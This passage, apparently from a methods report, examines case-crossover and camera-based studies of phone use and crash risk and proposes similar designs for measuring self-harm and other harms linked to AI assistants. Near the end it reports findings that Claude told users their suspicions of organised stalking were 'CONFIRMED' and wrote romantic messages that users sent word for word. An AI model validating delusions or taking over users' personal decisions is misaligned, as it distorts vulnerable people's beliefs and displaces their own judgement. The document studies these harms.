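The Toronto study's correction also assumed that people made no calls outside the car (k = 0). With the study's own figure for driving time, its estimate of 4.3 would be too low if people made any such calls. With Young's figure for driving time, the estimate depends heavily on k. If people phoned a quarter as often outside the car as in it (k = 0.25), a call would still more than double the risk, which would also be consistent with the upper limit of 3.0 from the study of calls around a 9 pm price change.

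Some of the Toronto drivers may well have had a k of 0, since many people in the mid-1990s had phones wired into their cars. The call records provide a weak check on this. The drivers made or received an average of 4.1 calls a day. If all of these calls took place while they were driving, and they drove about 70 minutes a day like the Chicago vehicles, they averaged nearly 0.6 calls per ten minutes of driving. If the calls were spread at random, about 44% of drivers would have used the phone in the ten minutes before the collision even if calls were harmless. Only 24% did, which suggests that many of the calls took place when they weren't driving. But if the Toronto drivers spent twice as long on the road as the Chicago vehicles, the expected share falls to 25%, and a k near 0 is possible again.

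The most direct evidence comes from a follow-up that Redelmeier and Tibshirani carried out in late 1996. They tried to contact everyone who had used a phone in either window, 194 people by their counts, and reached 145. Of these, 72 were confident they had been driving in both windows. If time spent not driving had created the association, restricting the analysis to these drivers should have reduced it. Instead the relative risk rose to 7.0, with an interval from 3.7 to 15.5. If the drivers' memories were accurate, even the lower limit would imply a k of about a half at Young's value of p.

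That condition is doubtful, because the interviews took place between 14 and 29 months after the collisions, and few people can remember whether they were driving during a particular ten minutes on an ordinary day more than a year ago. Many of the 72 probably inferred the answer from their usual routine. If so, part-time driving could have inflated the 7.0 just as it inflated the 6.5. The subgroup is evidence against Young's figure, but much weaker evidence than its description, "drivers who were driving on both days", suggests.

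The timing gradient is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because harmless calls could produce the same pattern as a real danger that fades quickly. Suppose that calls are harmless, that people phone more in the car than elsewhere, and that most Toronto trips were as short as those in Perth. Everyone is driving in the last five minutes before a collision, but many were not driving at that time the day before, so the ratio is high. Sixteen to twenty minutes before the collision, most people have not yet set out. They are as likely to be away from the car as they were the day before, so the ratio drops towards 1.

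Young's correction is much less convincing for the Perth study. He multiplied its odds ratio of 4.1 by 27.4%, the average overlap among Chicago vehicles that had any, and got 1.1. But that average includes all the minutes when a vehicle was moving on the second day and parked on the first, and the Perth researchers had already excluded control windows in which the driver was not driving. The correction should use the share of each remaining window that the driver spent driving. If a 15-minute trip and a ten-minute window overlap at random, the driver is driving for an average of six of the ten minutes. Multiplying 4.1 by 60% gives 2.5, even if nobody ever phoned outside the car.

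The Perth drivers certainly phoned outside the car too, so a k of 0 is not believable for them. All of the drivers in the analysis owned or used a mobile phone, but 28% said they never used it while driving and another 49% said they did so only occasionally, though some may have been hiding illegal use. If they phoned less at the wheel than elsewhere, k would be above 1 and part-time driving would have made the published 4.1 too low.

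Young wrote in his conference paper that he had not provided "definitive proof" and that his argument did not apply to dialling or texting, but press reports were less careful. Tanner (2011), in *Cellphone crash risk overstated, study author says*, told truck drivers that, according to Young, talking on a phone posed virtually no increased risk. Tanner was reporting on a longer version of the argument, published in *Epidemiology*, which used GPS data from 400 drivers over 100 days. McEvoy, Stevenson and Woodward (2012) replied in a letter, *Cell phone use and crash risk*, which the journal printed alongside a response from Young. Young repeated his criticism of both studies in *An Unbiased Estimate of the Relative Crash Risk of Cell Phone Conversation* (2014).

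Two Ontario ministries and a Canadian research council supported the Toronto study, and the phone companies supplied records but no money. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers finance, paid for the Perth study. Anne McCartt, one of the study's authors, was the institute's vice president for research, although the paper declares no competing interests. Young's conference paper names no funder. He contrasted the Toronto and Perth results with four recent studies, including his own study of calls through a hands-free device built into the car.

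More GPS data would narrow down p but could not settle the dispute, which also depends on k. Young acknowledged that he had no data on calls outside the car. The Perth team had phone records for all three control windows and had asked the drivers which ones they had spent driving. Comparing phone use in the windows they kept with phone use in those they discarded would have given a direct estimate of k, but the published paper reports phone use only for the windows they kept. Later researchers could avoid the problem by watching people drive. AAA Foundation (2018) used video to compare the six seconds before a crash with moments when the same person was known to be driving.

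## Comparing users of AI assistants with themselves

Emergency care for self-harm is probably the best outcome for a first case-crossover study of AI assistants. It has a date and usually an approximate hour, hospitals record it, and lawsuits against AI companies already allege similar harm. Researchers could test whether people who came to an emergency department after harming themselves were more likely to have had a long conversation with an assistant in the six hours beforehand than those same people were at other times. The Toronto and Perth studies made the same comparison for drivers.

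Nobody appears to have published such a study of assistants by early December 2026. The closest work concerns Google searches. Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, asked people who had attempted suicide to download their search histories, and compared the weeks before each attempt with the person's usual searching. For 9 of 30 attempts, the pattern of searching changed beforehand. The researchers tested many features over four window lengths, so chance may explain some of these changes. They also showed that some patients will share such records and that the records can be matched to a dated event.

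### Dating the event and choosing the windows

A hospital records when a patient arrived, which may be hours after the injury. If someone takes an overdose at nine, asks an assistant at ten whether it is dangerous and reaches hospital at midnight, the conversation came before the arrival but could not have caused the overdose. Crash studies have the same problem when a driver calls for help after a crash. Researchers should use the earliest credible time of injury from the patient, the ambulance service and messages to relatives, and ignore every conversation after it. Patients' memory alone will often be too vague. Participants in the Google study reported 71 attempts over their lifetimes and could give the exact date of only 33. Patients interviewed within a day or two should do much better, but a six-hour window requires the hour as well as the date.

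The hazard window should last about as long as a conversation's effect, and nobody knows how long that is. *Alcohol Abuse and Suicide Attempt in Iran*, a case-crossover study of 305 hospital patients, used the six hours before the attempt because alcohol's harmful effects wear off after that. For a conversation, six hours is only a guess, and a window that is too long dilutes the measured effect. If a conversation doubles the risk for one hour and the window is six hours long, only about a sixth of the conversations in an ordinary window fall in its last hour, so the measured ratio drops from 2 to about 1.17. Researchers can guard against a wrong guess by planning several windows in advance. In *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, a nationwide study of antidepressants, the researchers divided the time before death into seven hazard periods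 before seeing any data, so they could not pick the period with the most striking result.

The control windows could be the same six hours on the same weekday one, two and three weeks earlier. People's use of an assistant probably differs between a Sunday night and a Tuesday morning, and matching the hour and weekday keeps that difference from affecting the comparison.

The person also has to have been awake during the control window. Suppose a patient harmed herself at 2 am after a sleepless night, and had fallen asleep at 11 pm a week earlier. She was awake for all six hours of the hazard window but only three hours of the control window, so she had twice as much time to use the assistant. If every patient were like her, a harmless assistant would show a ratio of about 2. This is the same as the part-time driving problem, but it is easier to fix because people can't use an assistant while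 asleep, whereas drivers could make calls outside the car. Researchers only need to compare equal amounts of waking time. If they use phone activity as the sign of being awake, they have to apply the same rule to both windows. Otherwise they would select control windows in which the person was already using the phone.

Researchers should also drop windows from before the person had an assistant, or from a stay on a ward that takes away patients' phones. They should keep ordinary evenings when the phone was charging in another room, just as a study of phones and crashes should keep drives when the phone was at home.

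### What counts as exposure

The simplest definition of exposure is any conversation with the assistant during a window. But people who use an assistant every evening are exposed in both windows, so they drop out of the calculation, although they may be at greatest risk.

Broadening the window to "any use in the past month" would be worse. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *Core Concepts* for drugs that patients take continuously. If everyone who starts a drug keeps taking it, nobody is exposed in the earlier window and unexposed in the later one. The only people whose exposure differs between the windows are those who had the event soon after starting, and all of them make the drug look harmful. A new habit of using ChatGPT would look dangerous for the same reason.

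A second choice is to define exposure as long use, such as more than an hour of conversation in the window. If the researchers fix the threshold in advance, daily users can again contribute to the study on days when they talk for longer than usual.

The third choice is a particular kind of reply, such as one that agrees with a user's hopelessness. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) shows how researchers might code such a feature. It tested 17 chatbots with scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts and scored, from 0 to 10, how long each kept directing the user to help after the user declined. Coders working on real conversations should not know which window a conversation came from. In *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021), reviewers read each patient's clinical notes before reading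 the searches. The notes helped them interpret ambiguous searches, but in a case-crossover study, reading the notes first could lead coders to see danger mainly in the hours before the injury.

### How many patients the study needs

Each discordant pair is like the toss of a coin. If conversations have no effect, a patient who had one in only one of the two windows is equally likely to have had it in either. If conversations multiply the risk by R, the chance that it was in the hazard window is p = R/(1 + R), which is two thirds when R is 2. For 80% power, the number of discordant pairs has to be:

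n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − ½)²

This gives about 68 pairs for a relative risk of 2 and about 460 for 1.3. The number of patients is much larger, because most of them will have had no conversation in either window:

| Exposure | Share of ordinary windows exposed (assumed) | Patients needed for a relative risk of 2 | Patients needed for a relative risk of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation | 10% | 280 | 2,300 |
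| More than an hour of conversation | 2% | 1,200 | 10,300 |

These figures assume that all patients have similar habits, and they would be higher if some patients chatted constantly and others never did. Using four control windows per patient instead of one would cut them by more than a third. Recruiting enough patients would be harder. Areán and colleagues approached 99 eligible people and obtained search histories from 26. At that rate, researchers would have to approach nearly 8,800 patients to get 2,300 sets of records.

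A study with many patients can still have very few informative ones. *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision* (Rudisill, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) examined 611 hospital visits by older drivers after crashes. Only 11 of the drivers had taken the painkiller tramadol. The odds ratio for tramadol was 11.4, with an interval from 1.3 to 102. The study also tested 18 other drugs or combinations, and 19 independent tests have a better than even chance of making at least one harmless drug look dangerous or protective.

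### A ratio of 1.5 without any harm

Suppose a study of 10,000 patients finds 300 who had a long conversation only in the hazard window and 200 who had one only in the control window. The odds ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 1.79, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If long conversations caused the whole difference, they would account for about 100 of the 10,000 emergency visits, which is too small a rise to detect in national totals.

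Now suppose that the assistant is harmless, but people are 1.5 times as likely to have a long conversation with it when they are distressed. They do so in 3% of six-hour windows on days when they are distressed and 2% on calm days. Nearly everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm was distressed beforehand, so the hazard windows fall on days of distress and the control windows mostly on calm ones. Of 10,000 patients, 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.98 = 294 would have had a long conversation only in the hazard window, and 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.97 = 194 only in the control window. The ratio is again 1.5.

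The measured ratio is roughly the true relative risk multiplied by the effect of distress on use. If distress multiplies use by 1.2, a measured ratio of 1.5 means a conversation raises the risk by 25%. If distress doubles use, the same ratio means a conversation lowers the risk by 25%.

Distress leads some people to assistants. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to an assistant in a mental health crisis, often because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. It also found that more chatbot use predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional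 isolation, so the influence may run both ways. Neither study measured how much more likely people are to open an assistant in the hours before they harm themselves, which the calculation requires.

Psychiatric drugs show how strong this kind of bias can be. *Association between quetiapine use and self-harm outcomes* (Hayes, Hardoon and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,082 people with personality disorders who had been prescribed the antipsychotic quetiapine. They harmed themselves at 3.59 times their usual rate in the month before starting the drug, and at 1.85 times that usual rate in the month after. A crisis evidently came first and led to the prescription, though the second figure alone would make the drug look dangerous. Hayes and colleagues think quetiapine may reduce self-harm in the short term, but the crisis might also have passed without it.

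Researchers could measure distress in both windows, for instance with short questions on the phone, and adjust for it. That would help, but if the conversation made the person more distressed, the adjustment would remove part of the harm the study was meant to detect.

### Search engines as a comparison

Another approach is to see whether something else that distressed people do shows the same pattern. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause seizures. Patients take these drugs for chest infections, which can themselves cause seizures. Researchers therefore also examine macrolides, which doctors prescribe for the same infections but which are not known to raise the risk of seizures. If seizures rise after macrolides too, the infection is probably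 responsible.

For an assistant, the comparison could be searching the web for help with one's feelings. Suppose 240 of the 10,000 patients did so only in the hazard window and 180 only in the control window, a ratio of 1.33. Dividing 1.5 by 1.33 leaves 1.13, so most of the apparent harm is gone. If the two ratios were independent, the interval would run from 0.86 to 1.46, and the study could no longer rule out either no effect or a fairly large one.

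The division is only valid if distress increases searching and chatting equally. Distress may not do so, because a lonely person may want somebody to talk to, which a search engine does not offer. The division also assumes that searching is harmless. Moon and colleagues found that 9 of 43 young people in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour had looked up the method they planned or used, so searching may sometimes add to the danger. If it does, the divided ratio compares the assistant with a search engine and could hide a harm that they share. Search engines also increasingly answer with AI-written text, which makes the two exposures harder to separate.

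Trang and colleagues warn of a less obvious error, in which dividing by the ratio for searches removes some of the real harm from long conversations. An empty evening might lead people both to search and to chat, without itself making self-harm more likely. If long conversations are harmful, patients will have had more of them before the event, and therefore more empty evenings and more searches, so searching would look harmful too. Trang and colleagues recommend analysing the comparison exposure both with and without adjustment for the main one, and treating any disagreement between the two results as a warning.

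### Comparing replies and model versions

Researchers can reduce the bias from distress affecting use by comparing only people who talked to an assistant about their feelings in both windows. The discordant patients are then those who received a certain kind of reply, such as agreement that things were hopeless, in only one window. Daily users, who contribute nothing to a study of whether people used an assistant at all, can contribute to this one.

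The drawback is that assistants respond to what people write. A user in despair may write a bleaker message and get a bleaker reply, so the reply could be another sign of the user's state. The audit of 17 chatbots used scripts at three levels of severity, and a similar test could estimate how much a message's severity alone changes the reply. But scripts are much shorter and tidier than weeks of real conversation.

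Which model version someone uses doesn't depend on their mood in the same way. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. If the case-crossover ratio were 1.5 while people used the older version and 1.2 after a switch, and distress increased use equally in both periods, the older version would carry 1.25 times the risk of the newer one. The comparison wouldn't show harm that both versions cause, and it would be misleading if the more distressed users stayed with the old version or left when it changed. Detecting a difference between 1.5 and 1.2 with 80% power would require about 1,300 discordant pairs under each version.

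### Allowing for rising use

The ratio also rises if assistant use is growing overall. The antidepressant study put its control date 364 days before the death, which matches both the season and the weekday. If assistant use doubled in a year, the same choice would give a ratio of about 2 for a harmless product. With a control window one week before the event, use would grow by only about 1.3% between the two windows.

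But a recent comparison window can fall within the same crisis. Of the 27 young people in Moon and colleagues' study who searched about suicide, 14 did so only four weeks or more before going into hospital. If a crisis had been building for a month, last week's conversations could have contributed to the event as much as last night's, and the ratio would be too low. A researcher who goes back several months to find a calm period has to account for the growth in use over that time.

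The case-time-control design corrects for general growth in use by adding a second group of people who did not have the event. The researcher matches each of them to a patient, assigns them that patient's event date, and calculates the same ratio for the group. Suppose 260 people in this group had a long conversation only in the later window and 200 only in the earlier one, a ratio of 1.3. Since these people had no crisis, the 1.3 measures the general growth in use. Dividing the patients' ratio of 1.5 by 1.3 gives 1.15, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.49.

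This correction fails if patients' use was growing faster than other people's, which is likely when a worsening illness makes them lonelier. In one variant, the second group is people who will have the same event later, because their habits should be more like the patients'. Neither version corrects for the extra use that distress causes in the last few hours before the event.

Ravera, van Rein and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison of pharmacoepidemiological study designs*, applied the method to drugs and car crashes in the Netherlands. For regular users of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, the ratio was 1.03 among 3,786 drivers who had crashed and 0.82 among drivers who had not. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.26, which the paper reports as significant, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.41. That interval cannot be right, because it is narrower than the interval for either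 ratio. Combining their uncertainties gives roughly 0.9 to 1.8. In an ordinary comparison with other drivers, the adjusted odds ratio was 2.03. Ravera and colleagues conclude that designs built for brief exposures probably don't suit drugs that people take for months, and the same doubt applies to studies of people who talk to an assistant every day.

### The self-controlled case series

In a case-crossover study, researchers start from the event and look back for conversations, whereas in a self-controlled case series they start from the conversations and count the events that follow. Both designs include only people who had the event, but the self-controlled case series uses all the time for which researchers observed them, including time after the event.

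Suppose 500 people had a total of 600 episodes of self-harm in a year, and each person had 20 days that followed a long conversation. The group then had 10,000 of these exposed days and 172,500 other days. If 48 episodes fell on exposed days and 552 on other days, the rates are 4.8 and 3.2 per thousand days, a ratio of 1.5. A real analysis would compare each person's exposed days with their own other days, because people differ in how often they chat and how often they harm themselves.

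The method gets more information from each patient's records, but its results are biased if the event changes later use, as self-harm very probably does. Suppose the assistant is harmless and people would normally have 20 exposed days a year. If episodes happen halfway through the year on average and the family then removes the app, each person has only about 10 exposed days. The days after the episode count as time without the assistant and without an episode, so the assistant appears to double the risk. If people instead use it twice as much afterwards, to ask about treatment or talk about what happened, they have about 30 exposed days and the assistant appears to cut the risk by a third. Control windows after the event would distort a case-crossover study for the same reason.

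Vaccine researchers have met this problem too. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found that hospital admissions dropped in the 28 days before vaccination, apparently because people who had just been ill put off the appointment. The study analysed those 28 days separately to avoid making the usual rate look too low. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* examines when this remedy works. The remedy is meant for short delays, but a suicide attempt might change how someone uses an assistant for months.

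Deaths are also a problem, because the method requires that the event not cut short the observation period. A case-crossover study that uses only control windows from before the event requires no assumption about what happens afterwards, so it can include people who died.

*The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (Denz, Saatkamp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a case series to handle trends over time. It pairs two people who were exposed at different times. If Anna was exposed on day 50 and Ben on day 120, and the effect lasts 40 days, Ben is the comparison for Anna from day 50 to 90, and Anna is the comparison for Ben from day 120 to 160. A hard winter or a general rise in self-harm affects both people in each period, and each person's fixed traits appear once with the exposure and once without it, so the trends and the traits cancel out. In simulations, the method gave unbiased estimates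 even when exposure and outcome both followed trends. It could suit a one-off exposure, such as a person's first use of a companion mode, but it too requires that earlier events not influence the exposure.

### Harms these designs cannot reach

These methods may handle the worst cases least well. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some chatbot users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. For someone three weeks into such a drift, last night and the same night a week earlier both include hours of conversation. Because the person is exposed in both windows, they drop out of the analysis, or the ratio stays near 1 even though the assistant caused the harm. Intensive use was common among the people in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, so a study could easily lose many of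 the cases that prompted it.

Self-controlled designs work better for accidents and decisions that quickly follow a particular answer, such as taking the wrong dose of a medicine, than for gradual harms or harms to non-users. A loss of skill has no specific date, and a teenager whose friends confide in chatbots may never have used one herself. Even with dosing errors, a person about to take an unfamiliar medicine has a reason to ask about it and is also at risk of taking too much, so the researcher would still need to know what happened when people looked up the dose elsewhere.

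## Recording ordinary behaviour: cameras in cars and logs of conversations

In naturalistic observation, researchers continuously record people's ordinary behaviour without giving them any instructions. Recordings from a camera in a car show whether a driver was talking, dialling or reaching for the phone, and when, to the second. A phone bill shows only that the driver was on a call. The recordings also include many hours of uneventful driving, so researchers can see how often the same people do the same things without crashing.

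### The 100-car study

*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from about 100 cars in an American metropolitan area over 18 months. Sensors picked out moments such as hard braking, and trained staff watched the video to judge what had happened. They found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. For comparison, the researchers drew 20,000 six-second segments of ordinary driving. Each vehicle supplied segments in proportion to its share of all the crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents, so vehicles with none were left out of the comparison.

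Dialling a hand-held phone had an odds ratio of 2.8 for a crash or near-crash (95% interval 1.6 to 4.9), while talking or listening on one had an odds ratio of 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8). Klauer and colleagues estimated that each contributed to 3.6% of crashes and near-crashes. The shares can be equal because drivers talked about six times as much as they dialled, if the odds ratios are right. The share for talking is much less certain, because the interval for its odds ratio includes 1, which would mean no effect. Where drivers were looking probably explains much of the difference in risk between dialling and talking. Taking their eyes off the road for more than two seconds in total at least doubled their risk.

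### What near-crashes can stand in for

The odds ratios covered only events in which the driver was at fault, and nine in ten of these were near-crashes. In a near-crash, somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. Klauer and colleagues pooled near-crashes with crashes because the vehicles moved similarly in both, and because the 49 at-fault crashes alone would have given much less precise estimates.

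Pooling crashes with near-crashes gives the right estimate for crashes only if phone use multiplies both by the same factor. Suppose every million trips produce 100 dangerous situations, whether or not the driver is on the phone. Attentive drivers brake in time in 90 of them, which count as near-crashes, and crash in the other 10. Drivers on the phone react later, so they have 80 near-crashes and 20 crashes. Phone use doubles the number of crashes, but the pooled count is 100 either way, so the study would find no effect.

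*Effects of Distraction Type, Driver Age, and Roadway Environment on Reaction Times*, by Higgins, Avelar and Chrysler, examined incidents from a later camera study. Drivers doing something that needed their eyes and hands, such as texting, had a median reaction time 40.5% longer than that of undistracted drivers.

Counting near-crashes can also make a danger look greater than it is. A driver who looks up from a phone and brakes hard may have had plenty of room to stop gently. Reviewers must also judge what counts as a near-crash, and they may be more likely to count an event if they can see a phone in the driver's hand. The obvious remedy is to record enough driving to study crashes alone.

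### Two answers from the same recordings

Between 2010 and 2013, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded 3,593 drivers at six American sites, using cameras in their cars. Algorithms picked out about 700,000 possible events, and staff who watched the video found 900 crashes more serious than clipping a kerb.

Two analyses of these recordings gave very different estimates for texting. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports odds ratios of 6.1 for texting and 2.2 for talking on a hand-held phone. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) reports odds ratios of 2.22 for texting (1.07 to 4.63) and 1.16 for talking (0.50 to 2.70).

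One difference was the driving used for comparison. The 2016 analysis compared phone use with "model driving", in which the driver showed no sign of distraction, drowsiness or other impairment. People don't drive like that all the time. Suppose texting triples the risk of a crash compared with model driving, and that drivers who aren't texting spend 50% of their time in model driving, 46% on other distractions that raise the risk by half, and 4% drowsy, at five times the risk. Their average risk when not texting is then 1.39 times that of model driving, so texting multiplies it by 3 ÷ 1.39, or about 2.2. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for predicting what would happen if drivers stopped texting and kept their other habits.

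The other difference was matching. The 2016 analysis compared driving before crashes with a sample of ordinary driving, without controlling for other influences on crash risk. Suppose young drivers do half of all driving and have three times the crash risk of older drivers, and that they text 10% of the time while older drivers text 1% of the time. If texting doubles everyone's risk, a comparison that ignores who is driving gives an odds ratio of 2.9.

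Owens and colleagues used a case-crossover design, so each driver was their own comparison. They matched 566 crashes to 1,749 six-second segments from the previous three months. Each segment had to come from the same part of the week as the crash, within an hour of the same time of day, and from similar traffic, light, weather, surroundings and speed.

They attribute their lower estimates mainly to this matching, and an older reanalysis supports them. Owens and colleagues report that Klauer, Guo and colleagues matched the 100-car events in a similar way in 2010. The odds ratio fell from 3.1 to 2.1 for complex tasks and from 2.1 to 1.3 for moderately complex ones. Klauer's team suggested that the odds ratios fell because the matching controlled better for differences between drivers. But the original sample already included comparison driving from each vehicle in proportion to its number of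 events, which controls for much of the difference between drivers, so matching the time and place may explain more of the fall.

A fall of the same proportion would take the texting estimate from 6.1 to about 4.1, which is still above 2.2. Other visible distractions explain little of the remaining gap. When Owens and colleagues changed their reference from driving with no visible distraction to any driving without texting, the odds ratio moved only from 2.22 to 2.18. The 2016 reference also excluded drowsy and impaired driving, which may explain more. Chance could also account for the rest, since 4.1 lies inside the 2018 interval. For talking, the analyses may not disagree, because the earlier estimate of 2.2 is inside the later interval too.

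Matching has drawbacks. Owens and colleagues found no suitable comparison for 24% of otherwise eligible crashes, often because the driver was somewhere unusual or out at an unusual hour. Phone use was about as common in these crashes as in the others, which is reassuring. If drivers slow down to text, matching on speed could also leave out any safety they gain by slowing, because it compares their texting with equally slow driving.

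### Looking and typing are worse than talking

The size of the risk is still uncertain, but all three analyses put talking well below the most dangerous manual tasks:

| Act with a hand-held phone | 100-car study, mostly near-crashes | SHRP 2, compared with model driving | SHRP 2, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) | 2.2 | 1.16 (0.50 to 2.70) |
| Texting | Not reported | 6.1 | 2.22 (1.07 to 4.63) |
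| Dialling | 2.8 (1.6 to 4.9) | 12.2 | Too few cases |
| Reaching for the phone | Not reported | 4.8 | 1.86 (0.44 to 7.81) |
| Browsing | Not reported | 2.7 | 0.68 (0.23 to 2.02) |

The matched estimate for browsing is an exception, but it is based on 12 crashes. Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2014) also found that novice teenage drivers had more crashes and near-crashes during phone tasks that required their eyes and hands. *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance* (Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues, 2013) combined video with drivers' phone records. It also found more crashes and near-crashes during such tasks, but no added risk from talking on any kind of phone.

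The difference is clearest in crashes that the driver could have caused. For all tasks that need eyes and hands, Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.83. It rose to 3.15 for crashes in which the driver left the road and 7.77 for those in which the driver hit the vehicle in front, though the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 1.65 to 36.6. A texting driver can do little about being hit from behind at a red light, so including such crashes makes texting look safer.

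Exact timing also mattered. When Owens and colleagues counted anything the driver had done in the 30 seconds before the crash, instead of the last six, the estimate fell from 1.83 to 1.31, because many drivers had reached for the phone or glanced at it and finished well before the crash. Studies based on billing records had to use windows of up to ten minutes.

The recordings also help with the dispute over the fourfold estimate from billing records, which depends partly on how often the Toronto drivers were driving at the same time the day before. In SHRP 2, only 84 of the 900 drivers who crashed had been driving within ten minutes of that time on the previous day, which supports Young's argument that the overlap is small. The dispute also depends on how often people phone outside the car. The drivers studied by Fitch and colleagues made 28% of their calls while the vehicle was in operation.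 If they drove for 70 minutes of a 16-hour waking day, they phoned about a fifth as often outside the car as in it. With Young's figure for the overlap, this would lower the Toronto estimate from 4.3 to about 2.1, or to 2.6 if they drove for 100 minutes. These corrections are rough, because Fitch and colleagues recruited only people who talked on the phone at the wheel every day, and because drivers with car phones in the 1990s may have had different habits.

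A fourfold risk from just talking on a phone now seems too high for crashes in general, but camera studies have not ruled it out for serious ones. Two thirds of the crashes that Owens and colleagues studied caused little or no damage, and none killed anyone. For moderate and severe crashes, the odds ratio for talking was 1.05, with an interval from 0.16 to 6.75. The data on hands-free calls are even more limited. One comparison suggests that these calls prevent nine in ten crashes, but only two drivers were on a hands-free call when they crashed.

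The risk of "phone use" is therefore an average over acts with different risks, and it can change even if none of the acts becomes more dangerous. Suppose talking multiplies the risk of a crash by 1.2 and texting by 2.2. If drivers spend four fifths of their phone time talking and the rest texting, phone use has a relative risk of 1.4. If they spend four fifths of it texting and the rest talking, the relative risk rises to 2.0. "Using an AI assistant" covers an even wider range of acts, from fixing a spreadsheet to asking whether a suspicion about the neighbours is true.

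### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The logs that AI companies keep resemble the car recordings. They contain the time and text of every message, in ordinary conversations as well as alarming ones. But a car camera also films the crash, whereas a log usually doesn't show what the user does after closing the chat.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of warning sign:

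| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap. The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

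OpenAI did not publish the sample size or the error rate of its detection system, but it warned that a system sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.046% of everyone else (fewer than one person in 2,000), it will report a rate of 0.07%, and two thirds of the people it flags will be false alarms. Missed cases can instead make the reported rate too low. If the system had no false alarms but caught only half the real cases, a reported rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of 0.14%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its systems have sometimes failed to block content because a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) underestimated how serious it was.

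A weekly rate also does not show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's standards. An update to GPT-5 reduced the share of such replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those that suggested emotional reliance. A bad reply is a proxy for harm, as a near-crash is for a crash, and either proxy could fall sharply while the number of injuries hardly changed. For example, an update could improve thousands of slightly clumsy replies but miss the few that would have led to an injury. Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. The clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

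### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe their methods in much more detail. They looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or taking over their personal decisions and actions. In one pattern, Claude told users that their suspicions of organised stalking were "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

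The study drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer product between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. It passed on 110,233 to the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which rated each on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, no one read the conversations.

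Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of users. If each user had ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could involve anywhere from 0.076% to 0.76% of users, depending on how often the same people had the affected conversations.

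The rate varies widely between kinds of use. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. As with phones, the overall rate therefore depends on the mix of uses. If personal topics have a rate of 8% and everything else has a rate of 1%, a drop in the personal share of conversations from 10% to 5% lowers the overall rate by about a fifth, even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

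Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. Four of the scales measured factors that might make disempowerment more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. The model gave exactly the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, and random guesses on a four-level scale would fall within one level of each other 62.5% of the time if every level were equally likely.

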